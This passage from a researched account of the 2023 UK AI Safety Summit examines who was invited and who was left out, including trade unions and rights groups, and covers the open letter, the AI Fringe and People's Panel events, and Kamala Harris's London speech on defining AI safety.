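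Interest was high, and the programme grew to 24 events. The additional partners were the Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs, and the British Standards Institution, which writes technical standards. Officials also held roundtables for senior business leaders, venture-capital firms and think tanks. According to the UK government, which published its summary of the consultation on the eve of the summit, ministers attended most of the events. Hundreds of people and organisations took part, and many more joined online.

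Participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda but also raised deepfakes, disinformation, financial crime, autonomous weapons, lost jobs, and bias that leads to discrimination. Some warned that complicated rules could favour the largest companies over small ones, and that Britain risked regulatory capture. Others wanted the government to listen to the public and to have social scientists and civil society help deal with bias.

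So several of the critics' arguments did reach officials. It is harder to say how much weight they carried, because the summary does not identify who said what. Officials also warned that a view in it might come from a single person and that nobody had to support a claim with evidence. The summary mentions jobs once, in passing, and does not mention trade unions, dismissal by algorithm or police use of face recognition.

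The government had promised that the four official events would "feed directly into the summit planning". They came too late to affect the summit's subject, which ministers had published more than two weeks before the first event, but they may have affected what the summit produced. Participants saw a need for a single assessment of the worldwide evidence on AI, which they thought Britain could lead, and the governments at Bletchley Park did commission a report on the state of the science. Officials could equally well have already planned this report before the events.

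### The published list

The UK government published the names of the confirmed organisations on 31 October, the day before the summit. The list included 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 organisations from industry and related fields, 27 governments besides Britain's and 7 multilateral organisations. Even at one person each, these 120 would have exceeded the planned 100 places, and about 150 people eventually attended. The limit was evidently flexible, and a seat for the TUC would have increased attendance by less than one per cent.

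Academic and civil-society bodies were the largest of the four groups, but the heading covered organisations with little in common. Sorted by their main work, they fall into five types:

| Type | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their centres | 17 | Berkman Center (Harvard), Blavatnik School of Government, Columbia, ETH AI Center, Liverpool John Moores, National University of Cordoba, National University of Singapore, Oxford, Oxford Internet Institute, Stanford, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, Université de Montréal, University College Cork, Birmingham, Berkeley, Southern California, Virginia |
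| Academies, research institutes and research funders | 10 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Cohere for AI, Institute for Advanced Study, Mila, Responsible AI UK, Royal Society, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Groups concerned mainly with extreme risks from advanced AI | 7 | Alignment Research Center, Center for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
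| Rights and fairness groups | 6 | Ada Lovelace Institute, African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation |
| Think tanks, policy groups and others | 6 | Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, Collective Intelligence Project, Partnership on AI, RAND Corporation, Real ML |
| Trade unions | 0 | |

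Some of these placements are debatable. Open Philanthropy was a foundation that funded work on many subjects besides AI. Cohere for AI was the research arm of a company that also had a place under industry. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency was a public funding body chaired by Clifford, so its listing under civil society is odd. Nor can a delegate's views be inferred from their university. According to the UK government, Marietje Schaake, listed with Stanford, chaired a first-day discussion of AI's threats to democracy, human rights and equality.

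The six rights and fairness groups were serious critics of the industry. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American group, had campaigned against bias in face recognition. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in Washington, worked on digital rights, and the Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser, promoted an open internet. The African Commission was an official body that monitored compliance with a human-rights treaty.

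Only the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, was based in Britain. Well-known British campaign groups such as Liberty, Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and Open Rights Group were missing. Their absence matters because many of the harms in dispute arose from decisions by British employers, police forces and government departments, which American groups had less reason to follow.

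The list included no trade unions. The closest body was techUK, which represents employers rather than workers. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for employment, did not have its own place, although the UN agencies for telecommunications and for education and culture did. Only six of the 46 were based outside Europe and North America.

Half of the 40 industry bodies had headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. Of the 34 technology companies, 18 were large and established, and the other 16 were mainly older and bigger start-ups. This group was broader than Clifford had described. It included Sony, the software company Salesforce, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the German defence company Helsing, which were not known for building the most powerful models. The organisers had made room for companies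 with other expertise or interests, so they could have done the same for unions.

Existing contacts with the government seem to have helped some groups get invited. The Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, Trail of Bits and the parent body of ARC Evals all had places at the summit and links to Ian Hogarth's taskforce. It was natural for officials to invite people whose work they knew, but the taskforce had recruited its partners for research on frontier models, so a union official was unlikely to be invited this way.

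### The open letter and its signatories

The open letter came out on Monday 30 October, a day before the guest list, so its signatories were judging the list from press reports, officials' remarks and what they knew of their own invitations.

Three organisations coordinated the open letter: the TUC; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed. They told Sunak that the summit was a "missed opportunity", a closed event "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks, when people were already losing jobs and being denied loans because of AI. They wanted the communities most exposed to these harms to take part on equal terms, both at Bletchley Park and in the work that followed.

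Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* named many of the letter's signatories. The British unions that signed included Unite, Unison, Prospect, the National Union of Journalists and United Tech and Allied Workers. Three large federations also signed, the American AFL-CIO, with 12.5 million workers, the European Trade Union Confederation, with 45 million, and the International Trade Union Confederation, with 191 million. These figures cannot be added together because many national unions belong to more than one federation. They count everyone the leaders represented, whether or not those members had a view on the summit.

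The human-rights organisations that signed included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression. Other signatories included Consumers International, the Open Data Institute and Worker Info Exchange, which helps drivers and couriers find out how the apps they work through use their data.

Individuals also signed, including academics and, according to Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, members of the House of Lords. Two signatories had advised the government on AI. Tabitha Goldstaub was a former chair of its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had been interim chair of the advisory board that the government disbanded that September. Others had links to the Alan Turing Institute but signed as individuals. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, found the letter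 in his email after its release, signed it and called it "perhaps historic".

At least two of the organisations that signed the letter were also on the guest list. Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, named Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the signatories, and AI Now's executive director, Amba Kak, attended on both days. The letter was therefore not simply a protest by people who had failed to get in. It described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" and did not claim that the government had shut it out completely.

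The letter received wide coverage. The Financial Times reported it first, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), which also says that articles before the summit tended to concentrate on excluded voices, the focus on frontier risks, and geopolitics. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), a tally by the letter's coordinators, lists 39 entries for online media, two for news agencies and eight for broadcasts, including the BBC's main evening television news. Some of the online entries are the same agency story on different sites, so there were fewer separate reports than entries. When the countries at the summit published their declaration on 1 November, it included a passage on the role of civil society, but Fortune (2023) reminded its readers that civil-society groups said they had been shut out.

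### Workers and affected communities

The signatories' main complaint was that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI". The guest list supports the complaint about workers. Camrose's reply shows that ministers had heard from unions beforehand, but not that any union would attend the talks between governments and companies. Christy Hoffman, the general secretary of UNI Global Union, an international union federation, called the exclusion "shameful" and argued that workers had to be involved from the first day of any plan to introduce AI across the economy.

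It is harder to assess whether affected communities were represented, because no single organisation speaks for everyone denied a loan or benefit by an algorithm. The Algorithmic Justice League and the African Commission could raise these people's concerns. But the government chose most of its civil-society guests for their research or policy expertise, and nothing on the list suggests that it looked for people who had been harmed themselves.

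Whether civil society's role was "limited" depends on what counts as civil society. It had more organisations at Bletchley Park than industry did if universities and academies are included, but six among 120 if the term means groups that exist to defend people's rights. ARTICLE 19 wrote on the first day of "a very few selected representatives". The AI Now Institute and other attendees agreed, describing those invited in their statement as "only a small subset" of the groups working on AI, who could not speak for all the communities affected.

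Paddy Lillis, general secretary of the shopworkers' union Usdaw, said it was no surprise that a Conservative prime minister would not engage with unions. He contrasted this with the pandemic, when ministers had worked with them on the furlough scheme and on reopening shops safely. Sunak's party had poor relations with the unions, many of which fund Labour, but the government's stated criteria are enough to explain their absence, since unions did not specialise in frontier models. A friendlier government using the same criteria would probably have left them out too, unless it made an exception.

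Unions attended an AI summit held by President Biden's administration, according to Left Foot Forward, a left-wing British news site. That summit dealt with a wider set of AI questions than Bletchley, but it shows that a government could discuss advanced AI with company executives and trade unionists in the same room.

### A closed event about remote risks

"Closed door event" was a fair description of the summit's discussions. Attendance was by invitation only, the press and public could not follow the roundtables, and Clifford later declined to tell MPs what individuals had said in what he called "closed sessions". The department also withheld the guest list until the last day. The government did stream the keynote speeches and publish the names of the organisations and summaries of the discussions. Diplomats often negotiate in private, and with both the United States and China present,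 a public debate might have produced less agreement. The secrecy about names is harder to justify, because publishing them earlier would have let people point out who was missing while there was still time to invite them.

The signatories' claim about speculation is only partly right. It doesn't fit the misuse half of the agenda well. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the risk from existing models was relatively low and that he was worried about the models due in 2024. By his account, the danger was uncertain but only months away. The claim fits loss of control better, though in calling that risk "remote" the signatories assumed an answer to the question that most divided safety and ethics researchers.

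The programme was also a little broader than the letter implied. One first-day roundtable covered risks from introducing AI into society, including bias, discrimination and election interference. The signatories' phrase "overly focused" allowed for some attention to other subjects, but readers of the headlines could easily have concluded that there was none.

Amnesty and others thought the balance was wrong because they could point to people AI had already hurt. Damini Satija of Amnesty International noted that Sunak had promoted AI the week before as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". She said the Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly targeted disabled people for fraud investigations in an earlier British trial of such technology. Amnesty had also found that a system the Dutch tax authorities used to detect false child benefit claims discriminated by race, and its victims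 were still waiting for justice.

In these cases the government itself used the harmful system. Open Rights Group made the same point about official bodies in Britain, and ARTICLE 19 criticised ministers for urging the police to double their use of face-recognition software on stored images. ARTICLE 19 also suggested that this record explained why the government had "carefully selected" its guests, but offered no evidence of that motive. Even so, a summit of governments and the companies that supply them was a poor place to examine how governments use AI, and British civil-liberties groups were the most likely to raise the subject.

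### Companies and the rules

The signatories also objected that the "very same corporations" that built frontier systems now sought to shape the rules for them. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group accused the government of "allowing businesses who create and profit from AI systems to set the UK's agenda". Labour's Alex Davies-Jones had warned in July that the "big players" would dictate regulations in their own favour, according to PoliticsHome.

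The companies were well placed to be heard. They made up a third of the organisations on the list, and their chief executives had been talking to Sunak since May. Clifford told MPs that the organisers drew up a separate, shorter list for the second day, with nine AI developers on it. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The other two were Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral, which Clifford considered an important voice because of its open-source approach.

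None of this shows that the companies wrote the agenda. The government could hardly have left them out, because any agreement to test their models needed their consent, and being questioned by 28 governments is different from making their policy. The signatories had a stronger complaint about the imbalance, since companies that might have to obey future rules could put their case in person and most groups that wanted stricter rules could not.

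They had some allies inside the summit. Byline Times had expected civil society to have no part in the second day, but Kak was there. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told political leaders and company executives that a few private firms were becoming further entrenched because they held so much of the data, computing power, talent and capital. Her speech shows that it was possible to criticise the companies to their faces, but one invited critic is a weak counterweight to nine developers, several of them among the richest companies in the world.

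### Present harms as groundwork for future ones

The signatories ended their case by claiming that dealing successfully with today's problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is the letter's most interesting argument because it would make the choice between present and future harms partly unnecessary, but they did not develop it beyond one sentence.

The argument has considerable merit. The Dutch benefits system was simple compared with a frontier model, yet the authorities failed to notice its discrimination or correct it promptly. A government that cannot find and fix discrimination in a fraud-detection program is not ready for systems whose abilities surprise their makers. Rules that require organisations to disclose how they use AI, submit it to independent tests and let people challenge its decisions would help with both kinds of system. Several guests argued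 in the attendees' statement that existing evidence of harm justified compulsory transparency and testing.

But some frontier risks need their own preparations. Work on present harms builds the habit of holding companies to account, but much less of the technical skill these risks require. A tribunal that can reinstate a worker dismissed by an algorithm cannot find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. For that, as Clifford had argued, the government needs early access to the model and its own weapons experts.

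The letter did not ask Sunak to give up work on frontier models, and participants in the official consultation had mostly accepted that work too. The Royal Society and the British Academy, both invited to the summit, took a similar position afterwards. In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, they and the other two national academies called for systems to deal with both AI's immediate effects on lives and livelihoods and longer-term concerns about existential risk.

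### What ministers and officials told Parliament

When Emran Mian and Clifford appeared before the select committee on 8 November, the Labour MP Dawn Butler told Mian that some organisations had felt left out or had not received an invitation. Mian thought the reporting before the summit had been "slightly overdone". He said journalists had set civil-society groups that cared about present risks against companies and technical organisations that cared about existential ones, a division that in his experience was "massively oversold". He said the department had published the names of the civil-society organisations that came, and he did not think they were interested in only one kind of risk. He added that the companies did a lot of work on bias and transparency.

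The list supports him on this point. It had seven groups concerned mainly with extreme risks and six concerned with rights and fairness. Two more organisations that specialised in the safety of advanced AI, Apollo Research and Conjecture, appeared under industry, but counting them hardly changes the balance.

Butler had asked about organisations that were absent, but Mian described the interests of those attending. Having experts on every kind of risk at a meeting does not ensure that the people who bear those risks are included. Mian did not mention unions, explain how officials had chosen among civil-society groups or say whether they had considered inviting anyone with direct experience of harm. When Butler asked about the government's links with outside organisations, he named the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK, the partners that had hosted the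 official events in October.

The next day in the House of Commons, Labour's Kevin Brennan asked Donelan why she had excluded the creative industries, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). He said they considered AI a threat to their existence and had received only "the sop of a side roundtable". The open letter had also mentioned artists whom AI was squeezing out. Donelan answered that the summit had lasted only two days and focused on frontier AI, so "not everybody could be engaged and attend". She said that she and other ministers had held several roundtables with the creative industries, and that the government was working with them and AI companies on a code of practice.

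Two Scottish National Party MPs complained that she had left out the governments of Scotland and Wales. She said that she had met her Scottish and Welsh counterparts shortly before the summit, but that AI was not a devolved matter and the British government had represented the people of Scotland. Peter Kyle, technology spokesman for the opposition Labour Party, had told PoliticsHome that neither he nor any of his front-bench colleagues or their staff had been invited to the summit itself.

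These omissions make it less likely that the government singled out unions, since it also excluded others with a claim to attend. Its explanations differed. It said that Scotland and Wales had no authority over the subject, and that artists had their own talks and a promised code. Camrose thanked the unions and offered them more engagement later. No MP asked Donelan about the unions in the debate.

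Later that month an MP asked the department to publish lists of the people it had invited and those who attended. Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister, replied on 28 November, referring the MP to the list of organisations that had attended and saying nothing about invitations. The official record therefore does not show whether any union or rights group had turned down a place.

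## 30 October to 3 November 2023: the AI Fringe and other public events

People without an invitation to Bletchley Park could discuss AI at other events that week, sometimes with ministers, regulators and technology executives. The largest programme was the AI Fringe, five days of talks and panels at the British Library in London, with smaller events elsewhere in Britain. Campaigners held their own one-day meeting, the AI and Society Forum, the day before the summit. The People's Panel on AI, a small group of members of the public, followed the Fringe and the summit and gave its verdict on Friday 3 November.

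### Who ran the Fringe and who paid for it

Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, ran the Fringe, according to Connected by Data (2024). *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the Fringe's own report, lists Milltown as one of 24 partners. The others included Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays, the law firm Clifford Chance, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Responsible AI UK, a network of university researchers.

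Faculty, a British AI company that described OpenAI as a partner, called itself a "founding partner" of the AI Fringe in *The first AI Fringe* (2023) and a "proud sponsor" in a party invitation (Faculty, 2023). The organisers' report lists the partners but not what each one paid, so it is unclear how much of the funding came from companies that sell AI.

The Fringe described itself as "independent from, but complementary to" the summit (King's College London, *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts*, 2023). The government did not run it, but relations were friendly. Michelle Donelan opened the programme on Monday morning. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she thanked Milltown Partners and called such events "absolutely crucial" to making sure that ministers heard the voices of broader society.

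The Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the British Standards Institution were partners in both the AI Fringe and the government's October consultation. At least eight of the Fringe's 24 partners had places at Bletchley Park, including Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The partners included no trade union and none of the well-known British civil-liberties groups that were missing from the summit's guest list.

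The founders did not necessarily object to the summit's focus either. Angie Ma, a co-founder of Faculty, said the government was right to concentrate on the most recent advances. Her complaint was milder than the open letter's. She argued for the Fringe on the grounds that a summit of governments could hold only so many people, while many others had something to contribute.

### Five days at the British Library

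*AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) lists the theme of each day. Monday was "AI for everyone" and Tuesday dealt with defining AI safety in practice. Wednesday covered biology, people, culture and climate, Thursday covered work, safety, law and democracy, and Friday looked at what should come next. The programme therefore covered the subjects that the scope paper had left to other forums. The organisers filmed the main sessions and put them online, but their report gives no attendance figures.

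On Monday afternoon the Labour MP Harriet Harman, the company director Adrian Joseph and Linda Bonyo, founder of the Lawyers Hub in Kenya, discussed how to stop AI from widening gaps in society. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher who also worked with Responsible AI UK, recorded in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) that Bonyo described her journey into Britain and asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa. Neff took this as a sign of how much is lost when access to such conversations is closed. The remark also applied to the Fringe, because people abroad could watch the recordings but few could come to London and ask a question.

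Tuesday's sessions addressed the meaning of "safety". Speakers on one panel asked what lessons from established safety regulation, which manages a broad range of risks, not only the most extreme ones, could apply to AI. In another session, the computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt talked with Chloe Smith, a Conservative MP who had stood in for Donelan as Technology Secretary that summer. In the next day's *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023), Neff quoted Shadbolt as saying of frontier models that "there is nothing at home in the circuits" and that they would not become conscious.

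Shadbolt's point may calm some fears, but a system could weaken human control without being conscious. He also said that AI's effects could spread across public services, so it was not a stand-alone risk, and that schools should teach children a new kind of "digital civics".

Work was the main subject on Thursday morning. The ten speakers announced in Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) came from bodies such as Lloyds Banking Group, Faculty, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the professional association for personnel managers, and none represented a trade union. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity, had held a full-day event on the same subject at the Shard on Wednesday. The announcement of that event, Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *IFOW x AI Fringe Summit* (2023), contrasted the "here-and-now" of working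 lives with Bletchley's attention to the "x-risk" of "god-like" AI. The contrast was unfair to the summit, whose agenda also included misuse by people.

British regulators also took part. DRCF (2023), a forum through which four of them cooperate on digital matters, reported that its chief executive had joined a panel with officials responsible for competition, communications, financial services and data protection. The government had left biased lending to existing regulators, so someone worried about it had better reason to question this panel than to question anyone at Bletchley Park.

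The organisers published their report on 26 February 2024, with separate chapters for academia, civil society, industry and the People's Panel. Each group recorded its own consensus, which makes the points they agreed on easier to trust. The industry contributors wrote that talk of exceptional future scenarios distracted from AI's immediate effects. They wanted the government to prioritise public concerns about the present while also providing for existential risks. They also wanted clear rules and a practical way for people to seek redress when an AI decision affected them.

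The industry contributors thought the white paper's reliance on existing regulators was appropriate if those regulators had enough money and authority. But civil-society contributors wanted an act of Parliament that would let regulators demand information about AI systems and impose duties on the organisations building and using them. They thought the voluntary codes suggested at the summit were ineffective and the AI Safety Institute's focus on advanced systems was too narrow, because many risks arise only when a hospital or government office uses a model.

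### The AI and Society Forum

Groups with very different worries held their own meetings that week. The Citizens hosted a "People's AI Summit" on Monday, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants more public attention to the risk of human extinction, organised talks on Tuesday, according to Connected by Data. Promising Trouble, a social enterprise led by the technology strategist Rachel Coldicutt, organised the AI and Society Forum that Tuesday at the Wellcome Collection, a museum in London.

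Coldicutt (2023) set out her reasons in early October in *AI Safety is a Social Problem*. She argued that AI safety was "primarily, an issue of power and influence", though people often presented it as a technical puzzle, and that technologists look for technical solutions because they care most about technology. A Financial Times columnist had just regretted the lack of a "political Alan Turing" to crack the code of safety. Coldicutt replied that safety was a question for the whole of society.

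Besides asking for a more varied guest list, she argued that whoever sets the rules for AI gains a great deal of power, and that whoever sets them for the world gains global power. That includes the power to create new norms and to work outside existing social contracts, the understandings between citizens and their own governments. She therefore thought it telling that the press release announcing the summit had quoted five companies and nobody from universities or civil society.

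Coldicutt was right that technical knowledge cannot settle some of the central questions. Researchers can measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen, but that measurement doesn't determine how much help is acceptable, or who should bear the risk so that others can have the product. But she gave less weight to the possibility that safety is also a hard engineering problem. If nobody knows how to make an advanced system do what its makers intend, sharing power over it more fairly will not make it controllable. She also suggested, without giving evidence, that "an extremely cynical person" might connect Sunak's interest in technology with his job prospects after the election.

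Civil-society groups had spent the summer trying to widen the summit's scope and make it more open, but by October she thought that effort had failed. The Forum was free and meant for campaigners and people with direct experience of harm who were without the backing of a large institution. Those attending shaped most of the day.

Coldicutt (2023) reported in *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* that about 150 people attended and 40 contributors took part in 18 sessions. They discussed racial bias, AI at borders and in the justice system, automation in schools, union organising, and how money and power move through the technology industry. Abeba Birhane, a researcher who studies harmful material in the data used to train AI, gave a keynote. One purpose was to write an alternative agenda for Bletchley Park, showing what else a summit might have discussed. It was unlikely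 to change the summit itself, which was a day away and had an official agenda more than a month old.

### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data, one of the three coordinators of the open letter, organised the People's Panel. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder, with support from the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and a Cambridge research programme. The panel was a deliberative review, in which ordinary people, unlike respondents to an opinion poll, hear evidence, question experts and discuss what they have learned before making recommendations.

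The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for such exercises by lottery, wrote to a list of people who had agreed to be contacted. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, reported that more than 490 expressed an interest. The foundation then drew a stratified random sample of 12 from this group, using a lottery weighted to make the panel resemble the population in chosen respects. The members were aged 22 to 70, with equal numbers of men and women and an ethnic mix close to Britain's. They came from towns and rural areas across England, and ranged from people confident with AI to people with no experience of it.

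Eleven people completed the week. Tennison and Davies write in *Let's give people power over AI* that they included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and a tearoom owner. A group this small cannot show what proportion of the public holds a view. Volunteers from an existing list are also likely to be more interested in public issues than other people are, and nobody came from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

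The members arrived in London on Tuesday. At the British Library they heard Nick Clegg of Meta, then Shadbolt and Smith, and afterwards talked with Birhane. On Wednesday they tried out AI tools and visited the Hopes and Fears Lab, a cardboard structure in which members of the public had 15-minute conversations with scientists. According to an announcement by ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, the lab had toured Cambridge in October on two parked double-decker buses open to anyone.

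At a Fringe session on public voice, panel members asked, "Aren't we approaching this the wrong way around?" They thought the discussion should start with what is good for society and then move on to where the technology fits (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*). On Thursday they attended the session on work, watched recordings of the summit's plenary and questioned four specialists, including an official from DSIT.

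Most of the members were fearful at first, and several grew more hopeful as they learned what the tools could not do. ChatGPT, for instance, named Boris Johnson as prime minister because its training data ended in January 2022. The members' change of view is a good argument for letting people try AI before asking their opinion of it. It is weaker evidence about frontier risks, because the summit was mainly about models that did not yet exist and might not share those limits.

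Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published the seven recommendations on Friday:

- a global governing body for AI that includes citizens, independent experts and governments, with the global South taking part;
- a British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions;
- efforts to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities in schools, homes and workplaces;
- a safe transition at work, with training that employers might help to fund;
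- a continuing national conversation, including keeping the panel itself;
- inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs;
- openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" that investigators could examine when a model goes wrong.

Several of these are so broad that few people would oppose them. The flight recorder and the training fund are more specific, and so were the panel's red lines. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) reports that members did not want AI to replace judges or jurors, profile people in ways that undermine equality, or increase social division.

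After four days, the panel shared concerns with both sides of the dispute. Members wanted to hear more about climate change, the power of technologists and current harms, especially from social media. They also wanted more about practical ways to stop AI from being used as a weapon of mass destruction. They had no professional stake in work on either current harms or catastrophic misuse.

People from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google responded when the panel presented its findings. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, said it was the most important event of his week and that "we haven't heard enough from the people". The Ada Lovelace Institute also paid for an independent evaluation. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) quotes the evaluator, who on the Thursday called the project "highly ambitious" and said it was pushing the boundaries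 of public deliberation. The evaluator was judging the process, before the members had agreed on any recommendations. Henrietta Hopkins, whose firm ran the discussions, later said she had feared six weeks of preparation would be too short to do deliberation justice, but that she had given up none of its principles.

### A wider debate, or a stage away from the decisions

Participants in the Fringe generally thought that it had widened the debate. Clifford Chance's *The UK AI Safety Summit and Fringe* (2023) argued that the event had gone far beyond frontier risks and created "a more inclusive dialogue". The law firm was a partner in the Fringe, so it was praising its own event, but the programme supports the claim. The Open Data Institute, another partner, was less satisfied. Its *Sir Nigel Shadbolt at the AI Fringe* (2023) credited the Fringe with bringing balance, but presented the institute's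 own conference the following week as a chance to hear many voices that had gone unheard.

A more sceptical reading is that the Fringe gave critics a place to speak while the decisions were made elsewhere. Its separation from the summit was useful to ministers, because Donelan could praise the Fringe for letting society be heard without giving its speakers any part in the summit. There is no sign that the organisers intended this, and the Fringe did not keep critics quiet. Connected by Data helped publish the open letter on the day the Fringe opened and ran a panel there for the rest of the week.

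The timing made it almost impossible for the People's Panel to influence the summit directly. The governments published the Bletchley Declaration on Wednesday, the panel's second day. The panel presented its recommendations at 13:30 on Friday, the day after the summit closed.

People who attended both events could still carry ideas between them. At Bletchley Park on Wednesday, Marietje Schaake passed on calls to give randomly chosen citizens a role in bodies that advise on AI. On Thursday she spoke at a Fringe session on democracy that the panel attended. The principle behind the panel therefore reached the summit, but through someone who already supported it. The panel could also pass ideas to the summit through the DSIT official it met, but only on the summit's last day.

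The government had time to hear from such a panel, since Connected by Data organised one in six weeks and the summit took place nearly five months after Sunak announced it. Officials instead consulted mainly organisations and specialists. In their summary, they worried that public scepticism and fear were slowing AI adoption. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, Davies (2023) objected that officials had held few if any direct discussions with the public about this, and that they seemed to think the remedy was a publicity campaign.

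The panel continued on a small scale after the summit. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), two members opened a techUK conference in December, and the group kept meeting monthly by video, with Connected by Data's support promised until the end of March. DSIT and the panel both contributed to *Nothing About Us Without Us* (2024), a presentation on public involvement at an Alan Turing Institute conference in March. By then Connected by Data was asking the organisers of future summits to plan for a public review from the start.

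## 1 November 2023: Kamala Harris's speech in London

On the afternoon of the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI at the American embassy in London, about 50 miles south of Bletchley Park. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke for the United States at the summit on the first day, and Harris attended on the second.

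About 250 guests from business, civil society, universities and other governments came to the embassy, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023). Harris spoke for 15 minutes. She argued that "AI safety" should cover the harm AI was already doing to people. The signatories of the open letter had made a similar argument to Sunak on the Monday.

However, the letter did not prompt the speech. On 26 October, four days before the letter came out, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023) had announced a "major policy speech" in London. In July Harris had met consumer, labour and civil-rights leaders to discuss the risks of AI, and had rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public (White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor* (2023)). An official who briefed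 reporters before the speech said she had often asked of AI's dangers, "existential to whom?" American campaigners may have influenced her thinking, but she already held this position when she came to London.

### The argument

In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with the good AI might do in medicine, farming and fighting climate change. She then turned to cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and biological weapons that "could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often called these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She said they were "without question" profound and demanded global action.

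Other threats, she continued, were already causing harm and, "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four cases:

- an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm;
- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs;
- a young father who goes to prison for something he did not do, because of biased face recognition;
- people around the world who cannot tell fact from fiction because of AI-enabled falsehoods.

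After each example, she asked whether the harm was not existential for the person, family or democracy affected. She concluded that a definition of AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

The British government could have accepted that definition, because its own scope paper's was just as broad. The two governments differed over how much of this a safety summit could leave to other meetings, and more sharply over legislation. Harris called the companies' voluntary commitments "an initial step" and said that without regulation some technology companies put profit before their customers' wellbeing. She wanted Congress to legislate swiftly. Six days earlier, Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

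Harris did not mention AI systems escaping human control, which was half of the summit's agenda. Both of her examples of existential threats involved misuse. None of her four cases concerned work, although unions were the largest organisations behind the open letter. She mentioned workers mainly when describing what a group of foundations had promised to do.

### Two meanings of "existential"

Harris used "existential" in two senses during the speech. She first applied it to weapons that could threaten humanity's survival, and then to a man who loses his health plan, where it meant the ruin of one life. Researchers who study social harms were already familiar with the second sense.

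She also started from a claim few people would dispute, that a wrongful imprisonment can feel existential to the prisoner's family. Her four questions then invited the audience to agree to the stronger claim that such harms were existential. The official who briefed reporters had distinguished catastrophic risks, which were existential to humanity, from present harms, which "can feel existential to individuals". Harris also used the word loosely for the larger threats, since a weapon that killed millions would be a catastrophe but would not end the human race.

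Harris's use of "existential" drew attention. The New York Times ran the headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", and the White House included it in a round-up of coverage, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision* (American Presidency Project). Applying the language of the extinction warnings to a father in prison also gave present harms more equal standing, because it rejected the idea that his case was a lesser kind of problem. Humanity's survival does not make prison any easier for him, and anyone who gives priority to the people with the heaviest burdens, as many AI ethics researchers do, could accept her conclusion without first estimating the odds of extinction.

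Using one word for both kinds of harm does not make them comparable in scale. To compare them, a government would need to know how many people lose their healthcare or liberty through faulty AI, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much a given effort would reduce either. Harris gave no figures. Present harms are certain, and they add up. If an insurer's program wrongly dropped 100,000 patients, the suffering would be enormous. Courts and governments can at least reinstate patients, free prisoners and pay compensation, but after an extinction nobody would be left to put anything right.

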